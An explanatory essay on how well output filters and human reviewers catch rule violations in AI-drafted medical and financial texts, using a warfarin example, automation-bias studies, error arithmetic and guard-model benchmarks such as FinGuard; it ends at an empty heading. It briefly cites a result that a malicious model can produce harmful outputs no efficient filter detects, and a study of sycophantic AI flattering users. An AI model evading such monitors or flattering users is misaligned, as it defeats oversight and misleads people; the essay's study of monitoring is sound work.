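# Whether output filters and human review can enforce domain rules on AI outputs

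## The constraints and the two checks

Large language models, programs trained on vast amounts of text to produce text, now draft replies to patients, investment summaries, contract clauses and letters to citizens. Each of these fields has rules about what its documents may or must contain, and a model's draft is not guaranteed to follow them. A common approach is to let the model write freely and then check the result. The first check is an output filter, which is any automatic check on a finished text or a finished part of one. The second is human review, in which a person reads the text and can approve, edit or reject it before it takes effect.

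In *AI guardrails are not enough and governance teams should understand why*, Burt, Maietta and Posniewski explain why engineers like filters. Filters don't require retraining the model, engineers can update them without changing the model, and one set can serve many uses. The article is an opinion piece and all three writers work for a vendor, Luminos.AI, but these points are uncontroversial.

A domain constraint is a rule that an output must satisfy because of the field it serves, such as a dose limit, a required risk warning, or a ban on unlicensed advice. A ban on slurs is not a domain constraint because it applies in every field. Most problems with domain constraints come from ordinary error rather than sabotage. Burt and colleagues make this point when they argue that red teaming, or attacking a system to find its weak spots, misses most of the risks in typical use.

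### Three kinds of constraint

Some constraints, such as a dose ceiling or a required field, are computable, meaning that a program can determine whether they are met from the text or data attached to it. A filter that decides using explicit code or logic is a rule-based check, and it always gives the same answer on the same input. The weak point is usually the step before the rule is applied. To apply a daily ceiling to "400 mg up to three times a day", the program must first find the drug, the dose and the frequency in ordinary prose and multiply correctly.

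Other constraints depend on meaning. "Index funds usually charge low fees" is general information, while "you should move your pension into index funds" is personal investment advice, and no list of forbidden words can separate the two. Most filters for such rules are guard models, which are language models or classifiers trained or prompted to label text as compliant or violating. The labels can be quite specific to a profession. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025), a study of guard models' robustness, gives a list of categories that includes tailored financial advice and the unauthorised practice of law.

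The remaining constraints depend on context, meaning facts outside the output or professional judgement. The standard example is whether a drug is safe for a particular patient, because an accurate sentence about the drug can still be dangerous advice for the person who receives it. *Leveraging large language models for generating responses to patient messages* acknowledges this problem in its test set of single messages, some of which need the patient's current medications or history for an accurate reply.

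A constraint can move between these kinds. If the filter has the patient's medication list and a table of drug interactions, it can check whether a proposed drug interacts with something she already takes. Electronic prescribing systems raise such alerts. However, the list may be out of date, and the table does not show whether a modest risk is worth taking for a particular patient.

### One reply, from draft to delivery

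In an invented case, a patient who takes warfarin, a blood thinner, writes to her clinic through its online portal to ask what she can take for a sore knee. Hu, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI*, report that in clinics with drafting tools, the model writes a reply, which the clinician sees beneath the patient's message and either works from or replaces with a fresh answer. In this example, the clinic also runs a filter on the draft before the clinician sees it.

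The draft recommends ibuprofen, 400 mg up to three times a day with food. It tells the patient she has arthritis. It includes no question about what else she takes and no mention of bleeding, although taking ibuprofen with warfarin raises the risk of a serious bleed.

The doses total 1,200 mg, the usual daily limit for ibuprofen bought without a prescription, so a rule-based check correctly passes the draft. A guard model may flag the sentence about arthritis because it states a diagnosis that nobody has made. Neither filter has a basis for flagging the ibuprofen unless someone has connected that filter to the medication list, because the advice would be unremarkable for most adults with a sore knee.

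The clinic may also require a notice that a machine helped to write the message. A program can confirm that the notice is there, but not that it is true. One real draft in *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication* already ended with a line stating that a named person had reviewed and edited it. The physician did then cut the draft from 103 words to 59, but the line would have been the same if the physician had sent the draft immediately.

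The warfarin problem is therefore left to the reviewer, a physician with access to the chart. The physician has the training to detect all three kinds of violation in principle, but will catch this one only by remembering the warfarin or looking it up, and nothing on the screen prompts the physician to do either. After the review, the reply goes to the patient, who acts on it.

### Why an omission is harder to find

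Recommending ibuprofen is a different kind of fault from failing to ask about other medicines. The recommendation appears in the reply, so a checker can compare it with a rule. To notice the missing question, a checker must first work out what the reply should have contained.

These faults are common. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) built a benchmark from 100 real electronic consultations between physicians and specialists, and 29 board-certified physicians rated the possible actions in each case. Depending on the system, AI advice could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, and more than 80% of the severe errors were omissions. In *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, Shryock describes a Dartmouth study of 146,000 patient messages in which AI drafts often skipped follow-up questions.

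The most direct test of whether automatic checks find omissions comes from Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*. They took AI-style clinical notes and made copies with a single known error, either a missing fact or added or altered content. A second language model then scored the notes after reading the consultation transcript. They measured how often it scored the flawed copy below the original, where 0.5 is chance. Across eight designs of the checking model, the figure was 0.79 to 0.94 for added or altered content and 0.50 to 0.63 for omissions. Rewording the instructions or taking votes did not produce usable detection of omissions.

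It did help to have the model first list the facts that the transcript establishes and then look for each one in the note. This gives the model specific facts to check, whereas asking whether anything is missing does not. One version of this procedure flagged 24.6% of the notes with omissions and wrongly flagged 2.7% of the complete ones. A cheaper version flagged 36.9% and 6.2% respectively, so it still missed more than six in ten of the notes with omissions.

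The weakness extends beyond medicine. *AbsenceBench* (2025) found that language models are poor at spotting deleted passages. Its results support the explanation that attention, the mechanism by which a model relates one stretch of text to another, has nothing to relate to where text is missing. Placeholders in the gaps improved detection substantially, but a filter on a real reply can't insert them without first locating the gaps. In *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026), fairly small models reviewing lists of acceptable answers caught wrong additions six to seven times as often as missing items.

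Human readers may not share this blind spot. Fox and colleagues cite a separate experiment in which physicians caught omissions about as often as objective errors, though this doesn't show that physicians catch most of either. Subtle omissions are a particular worry because an answer with one still looks sufficient, a point that *An Expert Schema for Evaluating Large Language Model Errors* (2026) draws from interviews with domain experts.

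### After a flag, and who reads what

A flag can lead to a block, a rewrite or a referral to a person. *PLLuM* (Kocoń, Piasecki and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter called Guard, built for a family of Polish language models developed with government funding. Guard sits between the user and the model and combines lists of banned expressions with trained classifiers and a detector that masks personal details. If a complete answer fails the checks, Guard can return a fixed text, or it can send the model a repair prompt, which is an instruction to revise the passage that failed, and then run the checks again. When the answer reaches the user sentence by sentence, the user may already have read the beginning, so Guard stops at the first violation and sends a refusal.

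*SafeGPT* (2026) describes a system for company use that first rephrases or regenerates a flagged output and shows it to a person only if that fails. This saves reviewers' time. But the same filter checks the repaired text, so a violation the filter can't detect survives the repair, and no reviewer learns that the original was flagged.

Wrongly blocking an output can cause harm, so blocking is often not the safe choice. A patient who gets no answer about her knee may take whatever medicine is in the cupboard. Wu and colleagues scored a hypothetical adviser who never took any action and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, more than for the worst AI system they tested. Those cases were specialist consultations, where inaction is more harmful than it would be with most portal messages.

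Review comes in several forms too:

- **Every item.** A clinician reads each draft before release. *Implementing Artificial Intelligence in Daily Clinical Practice* would permit AI drafting of patient messages only on this condition, and only as a supervised feasibility study.
- **Flagged items.** The reviewer reads what the filter flags. Whatever the filter misses goes straight out, so the pair can never catch more than the filter does alone.
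- **A sample.** Someone who reads a random 5% of outputs can stop at most about 5% of the violations, however careful the reading. Wu and colleagues object that sampling cannot systematically detect rare but severe failures.
- **After delivery.** An audit can lead to a correction or a better filter. It cannot stop the message that the patient has already read.

### Automation bias

Reading every item would be the strongest form of human review if the filter had no effect on the reader. But a filter can induce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output, or the absence of a warning, without weighing contrary evidence. *Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) adopts the standard definition, "a heuristic replacement for vigilant information seeking and processing". The bias can lead to commission errors, in which a person follows wrong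 advice from the machine, and omission errors, in which a person misses a problem because the machine did not flag it.

Lyell and colleagues' experiment shows both. They gave 120 senior medical students nine prescribing scenarios in a simulated system, each with one medicine that was plainly wrong for the patient. The system sometimes gave no alerts, sometimes gave correct ones, and sometimes failed to flag the dangerous medicine and warned against a safe one instead.

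| Alerts | Scenarios in which students missed the dangerous medicine | Scenarios in which students withheld a safe one |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 8.3% | 5.3% |
| None | 49.1% | 7.4% |
| Failing | 77.8% | 64.3% |

The researchers had told the students that the alerts were occasionally incorrect and that they should always check the drug reference, which was available on screen. The participants were students in a simulation, so the exact figures may not carry over to practising doctors. But the same students did much worse when the alert system failed to warn them than when they had no alert system.

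The danger in the warfarin case is that a busy physician may take the filter's lack of a flag as a sign that the medicine is fine. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that this effect is reportedly strongest when a machine advises that a case is normal.

In this literature, "omission" can mean either content missing from an output or a reviewer's failure to notice something. Both can happen in the same case. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) argues that if a model leaves out a finding, the clinician can be expected to miss it too because of automation bias. This is an inference from older research on automation.

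### Two meanings of "enforce"

Enforcing a constraint can mean guaranteeing that no violation passes, or lowering the rate of violations to a stated level, such as one in a thousand delivered replies. A guarantee is realistic only for computable constraints, and then only if the code states the rule correctly, reads the text correctly and runs on every output. When a constraint depends on meaning or context, a rate is the most that anyone can offer, and a claim of enforcement is meaningless unless it gives that rate and describes the outputs it covers.

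People easily confuse the two meanings. Kocoń and colleagues write that Guard "enforces" safety, factuality and legal compliance before any answer reaches the user, but they report an about tenfold reduction in violations. On their ethics test, Guard caught 95% of violations with neutral prompts and 92% with adversarial ones. Guard may be a good filter, but it enforces the rules only in the weaker sense.

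To illustrate the measures needed for claims about rates, suppose a clinic's model drafts 1,000 replies and 40 of them break a constraint. The filter flags 32 of those 40 violations and 48 of the 960 compliant drafts, for a total of 80.

| Measure | Meaning | In this count |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | Share of outputs that violate the constraint before any check | 40 of 1,000, or 4% |
| Catch rate (also recall or sensitivity) | Share of violating outputs that the check stops | 32 of 40, or 80% |
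| False alarm rate | Share of compliant outputs that the check wrongly flags | 48 of 960, or 5% |
| Precision | Share of flagged outputs that really are violations | 32 of 80, or 40% |
| F1 score | Harmonic mean of precision and catch rate: twice their product, divided by their sum | 0.53 |
| Residual error rate | Share of all outputs that are violations and get through every check | 8 of 1,000, or 0.8%, if the filter is the only check |

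The same measures apply to a human reviewer, whose catch rate is the share of violating drafts that he or she edits or rejects.

Precision and F1 depend heavily on the base rate. If half the items in a test set of 1,000 are violations, the same filter catches 400 of the 500 violations and wrongly flags 25 other items. Its precision rises from 40% to 94% and its F1 from 0.53 to 0.86. Test sets often have high base rates like this. In the one that Kocoń and colleagues used, 1,000 of the 1,600 items were disallowed. Base rates in use are lower, though not always tiny. Hu and colleagues include a study of 100 hypothetical messages from cancer patients in which about 7% of AI drafts posed a risk of severe harm or death.

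Another limitation of F1 is that it gives missed violations and false alarms equal weight, even though missing a bleeding risk is far worse than giving a draft a needless second look. When Wu and colleagues scored clinical advice, they gave severe errors more weight than mild ones.

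## What arithmetic and theory say about combined checks

A filter that misses one violation in ten and a reviewer who misses two in three will together miss one in fifteen, if either check can stop an output by itself and their misses are independent. If either condition fails, the pair can miss a much larger share.

### Two independent checks

Call the base rate p, the filter's catch rate f and the reviewer's catch rate r. Of N outputs, pN are violations. The filter stops a share f of them and leaves p(1 − f)N. Suppose the reviewer reads everything that the filter lets through and catches the usual share r of the violations in it. Then p(1 − f)(1 − r)N violations remain, and dividing by N gives the residual error rate:

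residual error rate = p(1 − f)(1 − r)

Halving the filter's miss rate therefore helps exactly as much as halving the reviewer's miss rate, or as halving the base rate by improving the model that writes the drafts.

The results of combining a filter with human review depend heavily on which one makes the final decision. In an illustrative example, a model writes 10,000 outputs, of which 100 are violations. The filter catches 90% of violations and has a false alarm rate of 5%, so it flags 90 violations and 495 of the 9,900 compliant outputs. Only about 15% of its flags are correct. We assume the reviewer catches one violation in three, roughly the rate found in an experiment with planted errors, and, for simplicity, never rejects a compliant output.

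In a blocking arrangement, the filter stops all 585 flagged outputs, including 495 good ones. The reviewer reads the other 9,415, which include ten violations, and catches about three of them, so about seven reach their recipients.

In a flagging arrangement, the filter blocks nothing, and the reviewer decides on the 585 flagged outputs. The 10 unflagged violations are delivered without review. The reviewer catches 30 of the 90 flagged violations and releases the other 60. About 70 violations are delivered, ten times as many, with the same filter and reviewer.

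| Arrangement | Outputs the reviewer reads | Violations delivered | Compliant outputs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter blocks, reviewer reads the rest | 9,415 | about 7 | 495 |
| Filter blocks, no reviewer | 0 | 10 | 495 |
| Filter flags, reviewer decides on the flags | 585 | about 70 | 0 |
| No filter, reviewer reads everything | 10,000 | about 67 | 0 |

The flagging arrangement does badly because it stops a violation only if both checks catch it. The pair catches f × r of the violations, or 30%, and the residual error rate is p(1 − fr). With these numbers, it lets through slightly more violations than a reviewer working without a filter, though it requires about a seventeenth of the reading. It lets through seven times as many as the filter would if it blocked everything it flagged, because this reviewer overrules the filter in 60 cases where it correctly flagged a violation.

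Using the reviewer to block violations is also inefficient, because the reviewer reads more than 9,000 outputs to find three violations, about one for every 2,800 read. An organisation might reasonably have the reviewer spend those hours releasing some of the 495 good outputs that were blocked, but the reviewer could then also release violations.

*Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI* (2026) simulates the flagging arrangement for payment errors in SNAP, the American food assistance programme. It assumes that the AI flags 80% of detectable errors and that people correct 80% of the real errors it flags, so reviewing only flagged cases fixes 64% of detectable errors. If either rate falls to 60%, the share fixed falls to 48%, and 17 jurisdictions reach the target for payment errors. Adding ordinary review of unflagged cases raises that number to 25 if the AI's detection rate is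 the lower one and to 24 if the human correction rate is. The benefit of reviewing some unflagged cases doesn't depend on the exact values of these assumed rates.

Without such reading, only a better filter could reduce the 10 violations that go out unflagged in the worked example. In *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved under cryptographic assumptions that a malicious model can produce harmful outputs that no efficient filter can tell from harmless ones. This result applies to adversarial use, not to ordinary error.

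### When both checks miss the same violations

The figure of 7 for the blocking arrangement is based on the assumption that the reviewer catches a third of the violations the filter misses. But the filter has already removed the violations that are easy for it to detect. If those are also easy for people to detect, the ones left for the reviewer will be unusually hard to catch.

Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, worked out this problem for breast screening, where software marks suspicious features on an X-ray and a human reader decides whether to recall the patient. For two checks that examine each case separately, their result is:

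share that both miss = (1 − f)(1 − r) + covariance

The covariance measures whether cases that are hard for one check tend to be hard for the other. It is positive if they do and zero if the two kinds of difficulty are unrelated.

The example can show its effect if 80 of the 100 violations are easy and 20 are hard. The filter still misses 10, and the reviewer, working alone, still misses about two in three. These figures are also illustrative.

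| | 80 easy violations | 20 hard violations | All 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filter misses | 2 | 8 | 10 |
| Reviewer, working alone, misses | 48 | 19 | 67 |
| Both miss, on average | 1.2 | 7.6 | 8.8 |

If the filter and the reviewer missed violations independently, the pair would miss 6.7. Here they miss 8.8, so the reviewer catches only 12% of what the filter leaves, despite catching 33% of violations in general. With the same two catch rates, the reviewer could catch anywhere from none to all of the filter's ten misses. An organisation can't work out the actual number from the separate catch rates alone.

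Checks can have correlated misses even when they work separately. In *Modelling the effects of combining diverse software fault detection techniques*, Littlewood, Popov and colleagues (2000) assume that two methods of finding software faults work separately on each fault. They prove that the pair misses more than the product of the two miss rates if and only if the methods' chances of missing each fault have positive covariance across faults. Intuitively, a miss by one method is evidence that the fault was difficult, which makes a miss by the other more likely. The idea came from Eckhardt and Lee's 1985 probabilistic model, in which separately written versions of a program tend to fail together because some inputs are harder to handle.

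The same paper shows that repeating a single method is less effective than the independence formula suggests, unless every fault is equally hard to find. Suppose the filter in the table is a guard model whose verdict on a given draft varies randomly from run to run. By the independence formula, a second run would leave 1 of the 100 violations, but the true average is 3.25, nearly all of them hard. A rule-based check always gives the same verdict on the same draft, so running it twice would leave all 10 violations missed the first time.

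Covariance can also be negative, and then two checks do better than the formula predicts. Littlewood and colleagues think this is possible when different methods target different faults. A clinic might tell the physician what the filter has checked and ask for attention to what it can't check, such as missing questions and the patient's other medicines. Testing would be needed to show whether physicians could follow that division without neglecting everything else.

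Two automatic checks can miss many of the same outputs. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) tested detectors of machine-written text, including two from the same developer. The newer of these missed 36% of the texts that the older one had missed, but only 4% of those the older one had caught. Its misses overlapped far less with those of a detector from another developer.

A person and a model may make a better combined check than two models. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) compared how people and four AI models judged 999 images in a test of detecting synthetic legal evidence. The correlation between right and wrong answers was 0.66 to 0.84 for any two models, but 0.26 to 0.34 for people and a model. This is encouraging for human review, although the measure covers all right and wrong answers, not just errors, and judging images is quite different from checking a written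 draft.

A guard model from another company may therefore help, but it doesn't supply missing facts. *The Specification as Quality Gate* (2026), a paper on AI code review that reports no measurements, argues that a second AI check needs both different training and something outside the text to check it against. In the warfarin case, a second guard model from another company wouldn't help without the medication list.

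### What a flag does to the reviewer

The calculations so far assume that the reviewer's catch rate is the same whatever the filter does. That assumption is probably wrong, and it matters most for the figure of 70 in the flagging arrangement.

A flagged output is much more likely than usual to contain a violation. In the example, the chance rises from 1% to about 15%. The flag may also mark the offending sentence, so the reviewer has a specific question to answer. With 585 outputs to read instead of 10,000, the reviewer can spend longer on each.

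*Counting the Bandages* (2026) tested how expectations affect an AI reviewer that checked drafts containing company figures and could look up the original accounts. When the reviewer's instructions gave an error rate of 3% but the true rate was 30%, it made on average 7.2 fewer lookups per draft, on a task where nine lookups caught every planted defect. The extra misses came from the reduced checking, since the reviewer corrected every wrong figure that its lookups exposed. The experiment involved no people, so it supports the explanation but doesn't show how large the effect would be in a clinic or a bank.

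In the prescribing experiment by Lyell and colleagues, students who received correct alerts missed 8.3% of the dangerous medicines. If the reviewer in the worked example missed the same share of the 90 flagged violations, about 7 would get through. With the 10 that the filter never flagged, about 17 violations would be delivered instead of 70. This estimate is probably too low, because the medicines in that experiment were plainly wrong for the patient, whereas 85% of the flags in the example are false, and a reviewer might learn to dismiss them.

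The lack of a flag has an effect as well. To account for both, Strigini and colleagues give the reader two miss rates, one for cases that the machine catches and one for cases that it misses:

reader's overall miss rate = f × (miss rate when the machine catches) + (1 − f) × (miss rate when the machine misses)

If we put the miss rates of Lyell and colleagues' students under correct, failing and no alerts into the equation, alerts reduce the overall miss rate only if they catch more than about 41% of the dangerous medicines. If alerts caught 90%, the students would miss about 15%, far fewer than with no alerts. This calculation is rough because the failing alerts in the experiment also warned against a safe medicine, and because reviewers may change their habits as they learn how reliable a filter is. But it suggests that automation bias is a much stronger reason to avoid poor filters than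 good ones.

The equation also shows where improving a filter is worthwhile. In an illustrative example from Strigini and colleagues, cutting the software's misses on easy cancers to a tenth lowers the overall miss rate only from 18.9% to 18.7%, because readers find most of those cancers anyway. The same improvement on difficult cancers lowers it to 17.1%. Even if the software marked every cancer, readers would still dismiss some of them.

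### Sensitivity and threshold

A reviewer can catch more violations either by recognizing them more accurately or by objecting more often. *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (Langer, Baum and Schlicker, 2024) uses signal detection theory to separate the two. In this theory, every draft gives the reviewer some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Violations give more evidence on average, but some give little, and some compliant drafts look suspicious.

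Sensitivity is how far apart violations and compliant drafts look to the reviewer. The threshold, which researchers call the criterion, is how much evidence the reviewer requires before objecting. In the simplest model, with H for the catch rate and F for the false alarm rate:

sensitivity d′ = z(H) − z(F)

criterion c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

The function z converts a proportion into a position on the normal curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A reviewer who objects at random has H equal to F, so d′ is zero. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to object.

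In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checking AI judgments caught 44% of planted errors and wrongly objected to 10% of correct outputs, which gives a d′ of 1.13 and a c of 0.72. If they lowered their threshold until c was zero, without getting better at telling good outputs from bad, the model predicts that they would catch 71% of errors and wrongly object to 29% of correct outputs.

It makes sense for reviewers to object on less evidence after a flag, but a reviewer who did so with every draft would soon reject a large part of the clinic's correspondence. Among the 585 flagged outputs in the worked example, the lower threshold would catch about 25 more violations and reject about 92 more compliant outputs, or nearly four for each extra violation caught. Among all 10,000 outputs, it would catch about 27 more violations and reject about 1,840 more compliant outputs, or 67 for each extra violation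 caught.

Better sensitivity avoids this tradeoff. If d′ rose to 2 while the false alarm rate stayed at 10%, the catch rate would be about 76%. Giving the physician the medication list beside the draft might have a similar effect for drug interactions, because it makes dangerous advice look different from safe advice.

A warning to "be careful" adds no such information and may only make the reviewer more suspicious of everything. The closest evidence from people comes from misinformation research. *Re-examining the bad news game* describes a preregistered study of a game that trains players to recognise misinformation. Indian participants judged true and fake headlines before and after playing, and became no better at telling them apart. An earlier meta-analysis cited in the study had found that players become more likely to call headlines false, including true ones. Only one part of the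 study's own data showed this shift.

*Beyond Belief* (2026) found a similar pattern when it gave language models warnings about misinformation. On GPT-OSS-20B, warnings and example messages moved the criterion by 0.34 to 0.38 but hardly improved discrimination. There were exceptions, including Gemma, on which a bare warning improved discrimination somewhat. Sometimes a warning changes neither the criterion nor discrimination. In *Warning labels shift perceptions of sycophantic AI, but not its influence* (2026), detailed labels changed what people thought of an AI system that flattered them but did not reliably make them less susceptible to it.

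The best argument for warnings is that reviewers sometimes miss errors because they haven't looked. If a warning makes a physician open the chart, they gain new evidence, and sensitivity rises. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) lists three requirements for monitoring: the relevant information must be available, and the overseer must notice it and interpret it correctly. A warning might help with noticing, but it can't make a missing medication list available. It also doesn't reliably make reviewers put in the extra effort. The students in Lyell and colleagues' study had received such a warning and still missed most of the dangerous medicines when the alerts failed.

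Thresholds can also shift unintentionally. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) warns that an AI recommendation may change how much evidence a person requires, and so which errors they make, while overall performance looks the same. *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude* cites several studies in which sensitivity fell when thresholds shifted, contrary to the textbook assumption that it stays the same.

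If reviewers catch more violations after a training course, they may have become better at spotting them or may just be rejecting more drafts. An organisation that counts only caught violations can't tell which. *Beyond detection rate* makes the same point about the decline in detection during long periods of monitoring. Lower sensitivity and a stricter threshold for raising an alarm both reduce the catch rate, but lower sensitivity increases false alarms while a stricter threshold reduces them. To tell which has happened, the organisation also has to measure how often reviewers object to compliant outputs.

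### Reviewer time

All of these calculations assume that the reviewer has enough time to read properly. Naito (2026), in *Flow-by-Flow*, turns this into an inequality:

V × L ≤ C

V is the number of outputs that need review in a period, L is the reviewer time each one needs, and C is the reviewer time available. In the worked example, at three minutes per output, the blocking arrangement needs about 471 hours of reading and the flagging arrangement about 29. If the organisation has 100 hours, reviewers in the blocking arrangement must either spend only 38 seconds on each output or leave most of them unread. Either way, the catch rate r in the formula no longer matches the rate measured under better conditions. Experiments on short review times and rare errors test how far the catch rate falls.

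Naito's main argument is about growth. Suppose that reviewer time is fixed and is currently s times what the work requires, so that s = 2 means twice as much time as needed. Suppose also that the load, V × L, grows by a fraction g each year. After t years it is (1 + g)^t times its original size, and it reaches the limit when (1 + g)^t = s. Taking logarithms gives:

years until the limit = ln(s) / ln(1 + g)

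At g = 30%, an organisation with twice the reviewer time it needs reaches the limit in 2.6 years. Doubling its reviewer time again adds only another 2.6 years, while a permanent 95% cut in the load adds 11.4 years. A 14% annual rise in both the number of outputs and the time per output is enough to produce 30% growth.

Slowing the growth helps more. At 15% a year, the same twofold slack lasts about 5 years. Hiring at a steady pace only delays the limit, because a load that grows by a constant percentage eventually overtakes capacity that grows by a constant amount. Capacity keeps up only if it grows by at least the same percentage as the load.

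A filter that sends people only the outputs it flags gives a large one-off cut in their workload. Reading 585 outputs instead of 10,000 reduces the load by 94%, and at 30% growth a year it would take nearly 11 years to return to its original level. However, reviewers don't see the violations that the filter misses. Naito objects that a fallible automatic check needs checking itself, at least where a person is accountable for the result.

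More accurate models don't necessarily solve the problem either. In Naito's example, AI triples the number of applications to an agency while better screening halves its error rate, so harmful approvals rise by half.

Naito limits the argument to fields that meet four conditions together:

- Errors can cause severe or irreversible harm.
- No mechanical or formal check can establish that an output is correct.
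- A human reviewer or the organisation using the system is accountable for detected errors.
- Anyone may submit, so that volume can grow faster than the capacity to review it.

Patent examination, court filings and academic peer review meet all four conditions. AI-assisted diagnosis by a fixed medical staff does not, because the institution controls the caseload. For the same reason, the argument probably does not apply to a clinic that answers messages from its own patients, although its physicians can still have too little time on a given day. The argument also does not apply to outputs subject only to computable constraints.

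Naito proposes limiting how much work enters review, for instance by capping submissions per person and reviewers' hours. The hours cap preserves the time for each review but lets a queue build up if demand keeps growing. An organisation can see a queue, but it can't easily see what reviewers miss when they speed up.

Naito calls the inequality "an uncalibrated hypothesis about institutional capacity", and there is no direct evidence on how fast the time needed per output grows. The figures of 2.6 and 11.4 years therefore follow from an assumed growth rate and are not forecasts for any institution. An institution could calibrate the model by comparing the number of outputs each reviewer handles with the errors found later, to identify the workload at which errors begin to rise.

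## Benchmark tests of filters that judge meaning

Calculating how well combined checks work requires a filter's catch rate and false alarm rate. For rules that depend on meaning, those rates come mostly from benchmarks, sets of labelled texts that developers use to score a filter's verdicts. Guard models trained for one field usually do much better on these benchmarks than general-purpose ones. But many published scores don't show either rate, and few of the test texts resemble the ordinary mistakes a drafting tool makes.

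### From text to verdict

A guard model receives one block of text containing a written policy, the user's question and the output to check. *FinGuard* (Dou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) uses a typical prompt. The policy in the prompt lists violations with short descriptions, such as "false promotion or hidden risks" for misleading marketing. The prompt contains an instruction to assess only the answer, but it includes the question as context because "Yes, that would work" may be harmless or illegal depending on the question. The model returns "Safe" or "Unsafe" and lists any violated categories.

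The filter's label is based on probabilities, because a language model writes by assigning a probability to each possible next word or word fragment. Llama Guard, a family of guard models from Meta, begins its reply with "safe" or "unsafe". *TWGuard* (2026), a case study of guard models adapted to local language use, turns the probability of that first word into a score. Normally the model outputs the more likely of the two words, which amounts to a threshold of 0.5, but an engineer can use the score to set a different threshold. Lowering the threshold to 0.3 would flag a draft that scores 0.4, but it would also flag more compliant drafts.

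Ordinary software then turns the score into an action. A clinic might block drafts that score above 0.9, send those between 0.3 and 0.9 to a physician with a warning, and release the rest for normal handling.

The policy also needs a rule for missing information. The medical guard model in the *LingSante MedGuard Technical Report* (2026) must answer "Unsafe" if missing information leaves a serious safety concern unresolved. Under that rule, a filter without access to the medication list should still flag the ibuprofen advice in the warfarin case. It would also have to flag much other advice about medicines, most of which is safe.

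### Checking sentence by sentence

Guard, the filter for the Polish PLLuM models, detects whether a text is Polish or English and checks questions and answers separately. On held-out texts, Kocoń and colleagues found that its classifier for harmful content caught 93.6% of violations with a precision of 91.3%. The classifier for verbal aggression caught only 68%, with a precision of 64%. Its reported F1 is 0.76, but those two figures give 0.66, so one of the three may be wrong.

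None of these classifiers covers a domain constraint. Kocoń and colleagues note that engineers can add a new area, such as medical misinformation, by training another small component and switching it on without downtime. They would need to measure the new component's catch rate separately.

Guard's sentence-by-sentence mode shortens the user's wait, but a check on single sentences can't detect several kinds of violation:

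- **Totals.** "Take 400 mg with each meal" and "Take another 400 mg before bed" are both acceptable alone. Together they come to 1,600 mg, above the usual limit for ibuprofen without a prescription.
- **Missing content.** No single sentence violates a rule that requires a risk warning. The violation exists only once the answer has ended without one.
- **References.** "You can safely double it" depends entirely on what "it" is.

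Judging sentences one at a time can also cause false alarms. "Some people stop their blood thinner before taking ibuprofen" looks dangerous on its own, but not when it is followed by a warning to the patient never to do this.

Giving the filter all the text so far, not just the newest sentence, would let it resolve references to earlier text and add up doses. But the patient will already have read the first instruction by the time the filter detects an excessive total. The only reliable way to enforce a required warning is to hold back the whole answer until the filter has checked it.

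### FinGuard and financial rules

Dou and colleagues, most of whom work at Alibaba Cloud, started with 3,120 public documents issued by Chinese financial regulators. A language model extracted rules and examples of violations, and software grouped similar ones. Three senior financial experts then resolved overlaps between the groups and added violations the software had missed. The resulting taxonomy has 11 categories and 35 subcategories, including forced bundling of products, improper debt collection and insider trading.

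To generate conversations, the researchers next had a model write questions that sought help with each kind of violation, and disguise many of them with jargon or plausible business reasons. The model also wrote compliant counterparts, so that a question about how to fabricate financial statements became one about how to identify fabricated statements. The two versions share many words, so keywords are a poor guide to the right label. Several language models, including some with their safety training removed, answered the questions, and a group of models voted on whether each answer broke a rule.

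For the test set, three financial experts checked 1,050 question-answer pairs. They initially agreed on 86.9% of the labels. After discussion, they revised 108 labels and discarded 30 pairs on which they still disagreed, leaving 1,020. Dou and colleagues used the rest of the data to train FinGuard, which is based on Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

| System | F1 on questions | F1 on answers |
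|---|---|---|
| Flagging everything (calculated) | 84.3 | 47.2 |
| Qwen3-8B without special training | 16.69 | 22.91 |
| LlamaGuard3-8B | 23.94 | 28.87 |
| Qwen3Guard, loose setting | 11.16 | 19.42 |
| Qwen3Guard, strict setting | 35.50 | 73.49 |
| GPT-5.1 | 74.26 | 64.09 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 78.68 | 64.08 |
| FinGuard | 90.23 | 85.43 |

FinGuard scored 85.43 on answers, which are what an output filter checks. The best general models scored about 64, even though one of them, Qwen3.5-397B, is roughly fifty times FinGuard's size. Qwen3Guard, a general guard model, came closest to FinGuard in its strict setting. Its loose setting, which allows more controversial content, scored 54 points lower. That drop is more than twice FinGuard's lead over the general models, so a badly chosen threshold can matter more than the choice of model.

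The scores on questions look better than they are because 72.9% of the questions are violations. A filter that flagged every question would score 84.3, higher than every system in the table except FinGuard. Differences in the share of violations may also explain much of the gap between FinGuard's scores of 96.34 on data security questions and 82.11 on corruption questions, since flagging every question would score about 98 and 76 on those categories. Dou and colleagues suggest that data security violations are easier to detect than corruption.

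Dou and colleagues report no precision or catch rates, but F1 does limit what they can be. If F is the F1 score as a proportion, then:

lowest possible catch rate = F / (2 − F)

The catch rate is at this minimum when every flag is correct. For FinGuard's verdicts on answers, the minimum is 74.6%, or 235 of the 315 violations. At the other extreme, FinGuard could have caught all 315 violations and wrongly flagged about 107 of the 705 compliant answers, a false alarm rate of 15%. If its precision and catch rate were equal, both would be about 85%, and the false alarm rate would be 6.5%. These possibilities would have very different consequences for a bank. For GPT-5.1, the catch rate could be as low as 47%.

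### How far the FinGuard result carries

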